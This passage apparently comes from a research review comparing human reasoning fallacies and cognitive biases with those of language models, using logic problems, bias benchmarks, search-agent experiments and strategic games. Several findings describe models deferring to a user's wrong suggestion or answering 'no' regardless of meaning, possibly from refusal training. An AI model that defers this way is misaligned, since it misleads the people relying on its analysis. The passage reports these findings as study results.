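The rise from 18% to 34% amounts to about ten problems. It is statistically significant, but the changes in the yes-or-no version are not. GPT-4 also gave more correct answers than GPT-3, so it must have made fewer errors of other kinds. On the open questions, human-like fallacies made up about two fifths of GPT-3's errors and nearly all of GPT-4's. Many of the problems are famous, so some were probably in the models' training data, although Koralus and Wang-Maścianica changed the wording of several.

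*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) removed that weakness by using a program to generate new problems. The program altered simple logical forms at random and kept a problem only if the theory predicted that people would commit a fallacy. The researchers placed the problems in 12 imaginary settings, such as an alchemist's laboratory where "cosmic dust" may or may not be "transmuting". They gave 383 problems to 38 models and asked what, if anything, followed. They measured each model's capability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

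More capable models had a larger share of errors that matched the predicted fallacies (ρ = 0.36, p = 0.0265, where ρ is a rank correlation from −1 to 1). Capability had no detectable connection with accuracy, which averaged 41% and ranged from 19% to 92% across models.

Richardson and colleagues then reversed the order of the premises. This doesn't change the logic, but the theory predicts fewer fallacies, because "Sally has a king" now comes before the question it would seem to answer. Experiments on people have confirmed the prediction for a similar card problem. Across the models, reversal turned between 20% and 88% of the fallacies into correct answers, and the effect was statistically significant in 27 of the 38 models.

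Those percentages may overstate the effect of order. They cover only problems on which a model had already committed a fallacy, and a model whose answers vary would get some of those right if it saw them again in the original order. A fair test would subtract that improvement and also count the problems on which reversal caused a new fallacy. Even if the effect is real, it could come from the architecture rather than from human text.

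### How much the correlation proves

The headline correlation concerns the share of errors that match human fallacies,

share = (wrong answers that the theory predicts) / (all wrong answers),

and a share can rise while the number of fallacies falls. If one model makes 200 errors, 40 of them human-like, and a better model makes 100, 30 of them human-like, the share goes up from 20% to 30% although the better model commits fewer fallacies. Richardson and colleagues found no significant connection between capability and the absolute rate of fallacies. So their result does not mean that people who switch to a more capable model will see more human-like fallacies.

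The correlation is also modest, since differences in capability account for only about 13% (0.36 squared) of the variation in the models' ranking by share. Many of the 38 models come from the same few developers and resemble one another, so they provide weaker evidence than 38 separate cases would. However, the correlation was somewhat stronger (ρ = 0.49) when the researchers measured capability by the computing power used in training, which they could estimate for 19 of the models.

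Richardson and colleagues also gave reasoning models little room to reason, limiting them to 2,400 tokens of thinking and prompting them for a succinct answer. Even so, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did strikingly well. They report that reversal blocked 50% of its fallacies, with a test statistic of 0.58, which is exactly the result that two fallacies in the whole set, one of them blocked, would produce. The corresponding figures for a 2025 version of GPT-4o, which has a higher Chatbot Arena rating but does not reason at length before it answers, imply about 65 fallacies. If these reconstructed counts are right, training a model to reason affects the number of human-like fallacies far more than general capability does.

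All 38 models date from early 2025 or before, and newer models are much better at long deductions. In 2026, models produced long mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The flat line for correctness in the 2025 study is therefore very weak evidence about the logical ability of current models.

But such proofs do not show how often a model commits a fallacy in ordinary prose. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a model that works with it can find and fix its mistakes before anyone relies on them. Nothing like Lean checks the answers in the test by Richardson and colleagues or in most intelligence assessments. Nobody appears to have repeated either test of the erotetic theory on models of this generation. These models may well make far fewer errors on the 383 problems, but it is unknown whether the remaining errors would still be human-like.

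### Models that are more logical than people

There is some evidence that newer models err in the opposite direction, by following formal logic where ordinary speakers don't. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages. In one problem, Mary has said that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and he hasn't mown it. Has he been paid? People answered "no" to problems of this type more than 88% of the time. In formal logic, this inference is a fallacy called denying the antecedent, because Mary never said what would happen if Paul didn't mow the lawn.

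Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly kept to the formal meaning. Another eight, including Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini, read "if" as "only if", even where that makes no sense. For example, when someone says that there is pizza in the oven if John is hungry, the pizza is presumably there either way. People took such sentences to mean this 57% of the time, but the models almost never did. So even the eight models that agreed with people about the lawn seem to have applied a fixed rule.

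Most speakers would expect Mary to mean "only if", so it would be odd to call the human answer about the lawn a mistake. Deterrence relies on the same expectation. A government that says "if you cross the border, we will strike" wants its rival to infer that staying put is safe. A model that reads the threat strictly logically might not make that inference.

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, looked for this tendency in open-weight reasoning models. They wrote 200 problems in ten patterns, and in six of the patterns formal logic and everyday judgement give different answers. For example, standard logic allows the step from "you are obliged to tell the truth" to "you are obliged to tell the truth or lie", which hardly anyone would accept. The same rule would turn a military order to hold fire into an order to hold fire or open fire.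 On problems in these six patterns, each answer scored 1 if it followed formal logic, −1 if it followed everyday judgement and 0 if the model left the question undecided.

Reasoning models did almost perfectly when formal logic and everyday judgement agreed, and tended to side with formal logic when they didn't. Asking them to use common sense helped only partly, and two OpenAI models still averaged close to zero. Models without reasoning training, when prompted to think step by step, often came closer to everyday judgement, even when they had the same pretrained base as a reasoning model. This suggests that later training can move a model away from the human habits of inference in its pretraining text. However, specialists in logic provided the everyday answers, and Ozeki and colleagues did not check them against ordinary people's answers. Morosi and colleagues, who did test people, found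 no overall difference between reasoning models and others.

### Informal fallacies

Many bad arguments about war and peace have no flaw in their form. A false dilemma offers two options when there are more. "Either we strike now or they will overrun us, and we cannot let them overrun us, so we must strike" is valid, but its first premise leaves out other options. A slippery slope argument predicts that one step will lead through several others to disaster. During the Cold War, American officials warned that if one country in Southeast Asia became communist, its neighbours would follow one after another. If each of four such steps has a 70% chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of all four is 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24. Calling the final disaster likely is then an error, but only if the 70% estimate is about right.

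That dependence on facts makes informal fallacies hard to score, because no program can generate the correct answers as it can for the card problems. This may be why there seems to be no good comparison of how often people and models use false dilemmas or slippery slopes in their own arguments. The results on syllogisms are a poor guide to these fallacies, since a model can reason validly from a premise that leaves out the best option.

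Some evidence concerns a related fallacy, false cause, which is treating events as cause and effect without good reason. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with people on the tendency to see links that the statistics don't support, as Londoners did when they looked for a design in the German bombing. The researchers identified patterns of internal activity that accompany such inferences. By adjusting these patterns in open-source models, they reduced conspiracy-like reasoning, in which unrelated events appear to be parts of a plan. The same tendency could lead a model to tell an analyst that two unrelated troop movements are connected.

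## Biases in judgement and choice, and whether longer reasoning removes them

Much of a strategist's work is making estimates and choices for which formal logic gives little guidance. Psychologists have studied people's biases in such judgements for decades, and researchers have now given language models the problems used in those studies.

In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 made several human-like errors on classic problems. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, recount that GPT-3 otherwise did as well as people or better, but that small changes in wording could make its answers much worse, probably because the original problems were in its training data. They also describe a study by Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues (2023), who gave a series of OpenAI models questions with a tempting wrong answer.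 In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The smallest models mostly gave strange answers, larger ones gave the tempting answer, and GPT-4 was nearly always right, so the human-like error was typical of models of intermediate ability.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven early models twelve problems, ten times each. GPT-4 reasoned its way to the right answer 69% of the time. When the models were wrong, they mostly did not make the typical human mistake, so a model can do badly on a test of human biases without having those biases. Even for Claude 2, whose errors looked the most human, that mistake accounted for only 37% of the wrong answers.

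### Choices and beliefs

The largest survey, *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), tests 45 models for eight biases. The researchers worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios, filled in each one in 25 ways, and wrote every prompt at five levels of detail. They collected more than 2.8 million answers and used a program to identify which option each answer favoured. Averaged over the eight biases, the share of answers favouring the biased option ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for a half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

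Larger models showed less bias, up to a point. Within the Qwen2.5 series, the rate fell from 57% at half a billion parameters to 31% at 32 billion, and was still 31% at 72 billion. Knipper and colleagues also report a 39.5% improvement for models above 32 billion parameters. This figure is hard to use because they describe it in the abstract as the share of cases in which size helps, and in the conclusion as the largest reduction in bias.

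More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases. Availability errors, which come from judging probability by ease of recall, fell from 28% to 13% of answers when the prompt set out the steps to follow and described a good answer. But overattribution, the habit of explaining people's actions by their character rather than their circumstances, rose from 33% to 48% when the prompt listed the steps. The added detail may have drawn attention to the misleading parts of the scenario. A government makes this error when it mistakes another's precautions for hostility.

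Some answers counted as biased are defensible. The models did worst on representativeness (judging by resemblance to a type), giving biased answers 53% of the time. In an example from Knipper and colleagues, one of two strangers is an electrician, the other is a therapist, and one of them wears overalls and boots. The supposedly unbiased answer is that either could be the therapist. But if electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, Bayes' rule makes the person in overalls more likely to be the electrician. The score also counts every answer that does not match the human bias as resistance, so a model that made the opposite error would look unbiased.

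*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) separates questions about preferences from questions about beliefs. In one preference question, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In a second version, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In both versions, the safe option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the safe option in the first version and the gamble in the second. Belief questions ask for an estimate or a probability, as in Heuer's problem about the Cambodian fighter.

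Twelve models answered six preference questions and ten belief questions, 100 times each. The table shows the results for the largest model in each of four families.

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like errors (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

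Newer and larger models were more human-like in their preferences and more rational in their beliefs. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one preference question, while Claude 3 Opus did so for four. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two belief questions correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly.

Memorisation of these famous questions could explain part of the improvement in beliefs. But Bini and colleagues also found it in a forecasting task with fresh data. The models watched a series of numbers in which each value depended partly on the last,

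xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where ρ is the share of each value that carries over to the next and εₜ is random noise. People's forecasts imply a ρ that is too high, so they expect a run of high values to last longer than it will. The smaller models made the same error, while the larger ones came close to the true ρ. An analyst with this bias would read too much into a run of border incidents.

Bini and colleagues suggest that human feedback makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power improve their beliefs, but they tested neither idea. Asking the models to think like a rational investor who maximises expected utility made their answers modestly more rational on questions about both preferences and beliefs. All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier.

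### Biases stronger than people's

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared versions of GPT, Claude and Llama with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models had a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing over acting) than people did. If models only copied the average of human writing, their biases should be about as strong as people's. In dilemmas between self-interest and the common good, the models were more altruistic than people.

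In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the omission bias again, along with a bias that people didn't have. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whatever "no" meant. Such a model would tend to answer "no" both to a commander who asked whether to withdraw a patrol and to one who asked whether to keep it in place, even though the two answers lead to opposite actions.

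People did not share the preference for "no", so the models probably did not learn it from human judgements. It may come from fine-tuning, which teaches them to refuse some requests. The stronger omission bias could have the same origin, or fine-tuning could have added to a human tendency already in the training text. The bias could also depend on the form of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier work on moral dilemmas and found that models' answers could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)".

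### What longer thinking changes

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive judgement, which slower deliberation can correct. If the thinking that a reasoning model writes out before answering works like deliberation, more of it should reduce bias. Kraishan tested this with 30 business scenarios from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. The seven models came from four families, each of which was compared with and without thinking (for DeepSeek and Qwen, using two sibling models). Kraishan limited thinking to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens and asked every version of every question ten times, making 12,350 calls in total.

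Raising the limit did not make the models think much longer. The table shows the average number of thinking tokens each reasoning model used.

| Limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept reasoning even when the limit was set to zero, so Kraishan excluded those answers and used the sibling models for comparison. GPT-5.1 produced a short paragraph's worth of reasoning at every setting above zero.

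Reasoning did not reduce bias. Averaged over the families, the absolute bias score was 0.03 higher with thinking than without (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). The interval allows a reduction of at most 0.01, compared with typical scores between 0.24 and 0.30. No model's bias reliably shrank as it used more tokens. In Claude and GPT-5.1, the signed score moved slightly further from the human direction. At the rate Kraishan estimated for Claude, going from no thinking to 620 tokens would lower the score by about 0.05.

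Most of the signed scores were negative to begin with.

| Bias | Mean signed score | 95% interval | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 | Human direction |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | Reversed |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 | Leans the other way |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | Leans the other way |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | Leans the other way |
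| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 | Absent |

Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction. Its mean score was 1.89 times the standard deviation of the individual scores (d = 1.89). On an 11-option scale from 0% to 100%, a score of 0.163 means the anchor pulled the answer about 16 percentage points towards itself. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment went in the opposite direction in all seven models. Kraishan found that only the framing reversal was statistically reliable after allowing for the small number of scenarios and for running six tests.

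Another instruction, to restate every number in the prompt before answering, reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average. This was less than a tenth of the bias and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

These results seem to conflict with the survey by Knipper and colleagues, in which the reasoning model QwQ-32B gave biased answers 20% of the time and the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B 31%. The gap was larger for framing (18% against 40%). Differences in scoring may explain part of the conflict, because a model that reverses the framing effect counts as resistant in the survey but as strongly biased in Kraishan's absolute score.

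Kraishan's study is limited mainly by its small number of scenarios and its choice of models. The models are mid-sized or from 2025, well behind the best of late 2026, and none averaged more than about 3,400 thinking tokens on any question, so the result does not show what a stronger model would do with ten times as much thinking. The questions may also give a model little to think about, since there is no correct share of test equipment to set aside for a new protocol.

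That lack of a right answer may explain some of the anchoring too. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, measured how far an anchor moved the estimates of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. On the index used, 0 means no effect and 1 means the estimate moves as far as the anchor. The model scored exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and about 0.95 on questions about invented quantities. People score about 0.49, and they anchor even when they know something about the subject. The anchor was the only information about the invented quantities, so using it may have been sensible. Like people, the model can be influenced by anchors, but it does not combine an anchor with partial knowledge as they do.

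Newer models can still give too much weight to what they see first. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, answer questions about fictional people and events by searching a small collection of documents. The first page of results always included one document that supported the right answer and one that supported a wrong answer. Putting the misleading document first made nine models choose the wrong answer 8 to 66 percentage points more often. When the models received all the evidence at once, the order had a detectable effect on only one.

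Opus 5's errors came from not reading the correct document. When the misleading document came first, it gave the wrong answer in 43% of the 142 trials in which it did not open the correct document, and in none of the 58 in which it did.

### Confirmation bias in the search for evidence

Kraishan's scenarios for confirmation bias give the model a ready-made list of arguments, but analysts also have to decide which evidence to look for. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies that decision with a game from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. The player sees the numbers 2, 4 and 6, which fit a hidden rule, and proposes other triples to test. Someone who guesses that the numbers must rise by two might try 8, 10, 12 and get a "yes". Every other triple that rises by two will also get a "yes", because the hidden rule is any three rising numbers. Only a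 triple that the guess rules out, such as 1, 2, 3, can expose the mistake.

For each player, Wason divided the number of tests that the player's guess ruled out by the number it allowed. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six of 29 players whose first announced rule was correct, and 0.24 for the others.

Jhaveri and colleagues played 80 games with each of eleven models, using new rules such as "all three numbers are odd" and allowing up to 45 tests per game. They counted each Qwen3 model with and without thinking as two models. The ratio was below 1 for all eleven, ranging from 0.14 to 0.72. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and within each mode, those with higher ratios tended to succeed more often.

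Thinking made the three Qwen3 models more successful but lowered their ratios. With thinking, Qwen3-32B's success rate at finding the rule rose from 33% to 41% of games, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. It seems to have made better use of the answers it received, although its questions were no more probing.

Two remedies that psychologists devised for people also helped some models. In Think-in-Opposites, the player picks a property of the last triple and builds a new triple with the opposite property. In Dual-Goal, the player looks for two rules, one for "DAX" triples and one for "MED" triples, which are all the rest, so a triple that breaks the first rule counts as an example of the second rather than a failure. Jhaveri and colleagues report that the remedies raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but their detailed results show that these figures apply only to the six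 models with thinking. For the five without it, Think-in-Opposites raised the rate from 19% to 25%, and Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%.

Reduced bias may not be the only reason the remedies worked. With Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50% to 59%, although its ratio barely changed (from 0.36 to 0.37).

Further training can also teach models the better habit. Jhaveri and colleagues recorded the tests that Qwen3 models proposed under Think-in-Opposites, then trained the same models to propose such tests without the instruction. The models improved at the number game and at a different puzzle about working out which objects switch on a machine. The 8-billion-parameter model also became better at correcting itself in mathematics. With five retries, it solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, up from 33%. The 32-billion-parameter model's gains in mathematics were not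 statistically significant. The original habit could have come from either pretraining or earlier fine-tuning, and these results do not show which.

Testing cases that fit a guess works well when the guess is too broad, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. Someone who believes that every mobilisation leads to an attack should look at past mobilisations, because a single one without an attack refutes the belief. The ratio is a reasonable measure in the number game only because most of the hidden rules there are broad.

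In another experiment by Xiao and Yu, the hypothesis came from the user, who suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the model to check it. The accuracy of two versions of GPT-5.6 fell by more than 40 percentage points. The suggestion had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Sonnet 4.6.

The models that did worse failed at different stages. GPT-5.6 often searched for the name the user suggested without retrieving the evidence against it. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved that evidence but often didn't open it. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened it but still gave the user's answer in 45% of those cases. Telling the models to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis therefore had mixed results. It raised accuracy by 30 points for GLM-5 and 23 for Qwen3-Next, but it lowered MiniMax's by 10.5 points, even though MiniMax opened more of the opposing evidence.

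This behaviour looks like confirmation bias, but it may be deference to the user, because the effects were smaller and less consistent when the models came up with the initial hypothesis themselves. The search tool also matters because it matched keywords, so searching for the suggested name tended to return documents that supported it.

### Persisting in a failing course

Studies of escalation of commitment seem to contradict one another, partly because they test different causes of it. Barry Staw's classic 1976 experiment tested responsibility, and found that people who had chosen a company division that then did badly gave it more money than people who had inherited the choice. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini and got the opposite result. Out of $20 million, o4-mini gave the failing division an average of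 $4.65 million if it had chosen the division itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had.

The benchmark item by Malberg and colleagues also tests responsibility, and Kraishan's negative score on it is in the same direction as the o4-mini result. Xiao and Yu told ten models either that they had done the earlier work themselves or that another assistant had, and found no detectable difference in any of them. These results suggest that models don't defend a decision more when it was their own, which makes sense if people do so because they want to justify themselves.

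Past spending is a separate cause of continuing a project. Bose described a project with poor prospects to gpt-oss-120B and, in one version, mentioned the money already spent. Across twelve combinations of wording, scenario and personality, mentioning the spending changed the share of decisions to continue by less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 35 points for people. But Bose also told the model that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, and a small bias is hard to detect in a model that almost always abandons the project. Imperatrice and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring Jev's probabilities, which did shift towards investing.

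Agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, can also persist with a failing approach because of the record of their earlier steps. Xiao and Yu gave models a made-up record of ten searches that had led nowhere and counted how often they then found a more productive line of search. For Qwen3-Next, the rate was 100% with no record, 87% after an equally long record of neutral searches and 23.5% after the dead end. The record's length accounts for 13 points of the drop and its content for 63.5. The dead end also had a detectable effect on seven of the other eight models tested, lowering their rates by 4 to 17 points more than the neutral record did (15 points for Opus 5).

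This persistence may come from a model's tendency to continue the text it is given, rather than from a reluctance to waste past effort. Ten searches along one path make an eleventh more likely. A record of failures can also make an agent perform worse in general. *The Cost of Failure* tested agents in a simulated environment and found that a record of failed actions lowered their success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text of the same length did.

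*The Cost of Failure* (2026) found a small gap even though the agents resumed from the same position with the same number of actions left.

The later experiments by Barkett and colleagues produced the most extreme figures. When two copies of o4-mini discussed the investment as equals, they backed the failing division in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other advised. However, the results table is inconsistent. It lists the share of the money that went to one division as 46.2% and 99.2% in the two conditions, which would average about 73%, but lists the overall share as 48.7%. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, so the 99.2% result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

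In the last experiment, o4-mini played an executive who had championed a declining division for two decades, held stock options tied to it, and faced a divorce and a child's college fees. It gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. The experiment had no control version without these pressures, and the stock options gave the executive a selfish reason to fund the division. All 2,000 trials used the same scenario. The result shows that o4-mini can play a person who escalates a commitment, which is relevant to crisis games in which models play national leaders, but it does not show a bias in o4-mini's own advice.

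### What reversed biases mean for inheritance

Of Kraishan's six biases, only anchoring ran in the same direction as in humans. If models simply absorbed the biases in human writing, all six should have. The reversals have several possible explanations, with different implications for the inheritance hypothesis.

One possible explanation for the reversal is overcorrection. Kraishan suggests that fine-tuning, which had already reduced human-like errors between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, may then have pushed models past neutrality. Pretraining could also contribute, because human writing includes many warnings about framing, and a model trained on them may overcompensate when choices are worded as losses. In that case the reversal would also come from human text, like the wrong answers to the altered Monty Hall puzzle. But Bini and colleagues found that models' preferences became more human-like up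 to 2024, so the trend would have had to change direction quickly.

The score for loss aversion may not reflect overcorrection. As Kraishan notes, a model that always chooses the gamble with the higher expected value gets a strongly negative score on those items, even though it has avoided the human error rather than reversed it.

Models may also have learned to be careful when they notice signs of bias. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) put a user's message before questions from the same benchmark. Five of the eight models showed a statistically significant reduction in bias when the message openly expressed a biased view, compared with a neutral message. But the reductions were between 0.02 and 0.04, while the models' biases without any message averaged 0.34 to 0.44, so caution of this strength could not reverse a human-like bias. The measure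 also ignored the direction of each bias, so it could not have detected a reversal.

The wording of the prompt can produce or reverse a framing effect. Bose found almost no effect in gpt-oss-120B when the prompt presented the problem as a routine task. When the prompt named the experiment, the gap between gain and loss wording was 62 percentage points, compared with about 50 for people. The gap was 79 points in an invented scenario, so the model was not just repeating a memorised figure. It may have learned how subjects in framing experiments are supposed to behave. Adding a sentence that described the model as sceptical and comfortable with disagreement reversed the effect, to −32 points in the classic scenario and −46 in the invented one.

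Kraishan argues that the choice of scenarios alone would not make four biases lean the same way in all seven models. But all seven answered the same five scenarios for each bias, so a quirk in those scenarios could have pushed them all the same way. The direction of each bias in people comes from other experiments, so giving the 30 scenarios to people would be a simple check. If their answers shifted the same way as the models' did, the models' biases would not be the reverse of people's.

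## Reasoning about an opponent: games and simulated crises

Strategic reasoning requires a model to predict what someone else will do, which it rarely had to do in the tests described so far. People often go wrong here by thinking too few steps ahead or by assuming their opponent thinks the way they do.

### Levels of reasoning

Economists measure how far ahead people think with a number-guessing game. All players pick a number from 0 to 100 at the same time, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player might reason like this:

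1. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is two thirds of 50, or 33.
2. If the others have worked that out, they will all pick 33, so the best guess is 22.
3. If they have worked that out as well, the best guess is 15.

*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) applies level-k theory, which describes this kind of reasoning, to models' guesses. A level-0 player picks at random, and a player at any higher level assumes that everyone else is exactly one level lower. A level-k player therefore guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. As k grows, the guess approaches 0, which is the game's Nash equilibrium because if everyone picks 0, nobody can do better by switching.

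But 0 wins only if the other players also reason their way to it, and they usually don't. In a 1995 experiment, Rosemarie Nagel found that students' guesses averaged 36.73, which makes the winning number about 24.5. A level-2 player, guessing 22, would have done well, but a level-10 player, guessing 1, would have been further from the winning number than someone who guessed 45. So players can do badly by expecting too much reasoning from others as well as too little.

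### Guesses by people and models

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five models 16 versions of the game that researchers had already run with people. They described the opponents, asked for a number and an explanation, and repeated each version 50 times. The table compares the models' average guesses in Nagel's two-thirds game with the students' winning number.

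| Player | Average guess | Distance from 24.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students | 36.7 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 9.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 21.7 |

All five models guessed lower than the students. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to assume more sophisticated competitors than people do.

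Press accounts drew opposite conclusions about whether models or people would win. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, a press release from the researchers' own institution, models often play "too smart" and lose. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, says they often outperform people. The experiment measured guesses rather than wins. The table suggests that Llama 4 Maverick did play too smart, but the other four models came closer to the winning number than the students' average guess.

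The low guesses may not show what the models believe about people, either, because the prompt described each model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model that could reason three steps ahead might therefore expect its opponents to do the same, which would look like projection but would follow from the prompt.

The models changed their guesses when the prompt described different kinds of opponent, so they did not treat everyone as perfectly rational. In a two-thirds game, Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 28 on average against people who had scored low on a test of reflective thinking and 8 against high scorers. The other four models also guessed lower against the high scorers, who had picked lower numbers in the original experiment.

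The wording of the prompt and the size of the model also affected the guesses. When Alekseenko and colleagues paraphrased the prompt, GPT-4o mini's average in Nagel's two-thirds game rose from 22 to 34, close to the students' 37. Among Llama models, the average fell from 53 for the model with 1 billion parameters to 18 for the one with 405 billion. Random guesses would average 50, so a small model can produce fairly human-looking numbers without reasoning about the other players.

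With only two players, neither needs to predict the other's guess. If the guesses are a and b, two thirds of their average is (a + b)/3. Unless both guesses are 0, this is below their midpoint, (a + b)/2, so the lower guess is always closer and a player who guesses 0 can never lose. In an earlier experiment, only 10% of students and 37% of people at academic conferences picked 0. None of the five models' 500 explanations for the two-player games identified this strategy, although Llama 4 Maverick's guesses against a conference audience averaged 0.9. Most people missed the strategy too, but this does not show that the models learned to miss it from people.

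### What models expect of people

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, tested a model's expectations about its opponent separately from how well it acts on them. When they told eight models how many steps an opponent would think ahead, most could work out the best reply even when the number was large. When the models chose the depth themselves, six of the eight usually stopped at level 3 or 4.

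Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli then changed only the description of the opponent. Against a human, five models typically played at level 2, two at level 3 and one at level 4. Against a copy of themselves, all eight played the equilibrium. Level 2 would have been about right against Nagel's students, so most of these models did not play as if people reason more deeply than they do.

One explanation is that the models had learned from their training data how far ahead people usually think. If so, they learned about this human limitation without acquiring it. Some models reasoned that another language model would probably play one level above people, having learned from them.

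People may also expect more of models than of one another. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 comparisons between models and people, describes an experiment in which people picked significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people.

In another game that Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli used, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 shekels. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, to which the best reply is 20 again. Because the best replies go in a circle, a player has to choose at random to stay unpredictable.

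In equilibrium, every number that a player uses must pay the same on average. Asking for 20 always pays 20. Asking for 19 pays

19 + 20 × P(the other player asks for 20),

so the other player must ask for 20 with a probability of 5%. The same calculation gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15.

The models did not mix their choices like this. Over repeated runs, they kept to one or a few numbers, often the extremes 11, 19 and 20, and making their output more random hardly changed that. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli describe these habits as rules of thumb distinct from known human biases such as anchoring. But they had no human players to compare the models with, and people also tend to choose options that stand out, which the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling called focal points. Whatever its origin, the habit would be a weakness in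 a model that planned patrol routes, because an opponent could learn to predict them.

### Results from other games

Whether models outplay people depends on the game. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares how models and 411 people play repeated rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs of varying complexity. The leading models won more often than people did. Mathematical descriptions of their play suggest that they also represented the opponent in a more sophisticated way.

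People did better than language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields and wins those where they placed more troops. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) found that people more often used well-judged rules of thumb of intermediate depth, while the models submitted simpler and more stereotyped allocations. People hardly changed their strategies when they knew they would face models, whereas they did in the guessing-game experiment.

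Across the comparisons in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, models tended to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. This is hard to explain if models simply copy how people play. The models may have learned from human writing that praises fairness more than people practise it, but fine-tuning could also have made them more cooperative.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested whether models adapt during a game. Four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and can put some into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gets back 1.6 but the contributor only 0.4. People start by contributing about half of their tokens and then give less and less. The contributions of Qwen2.5 models stayed level or rose, whatever the model's size.

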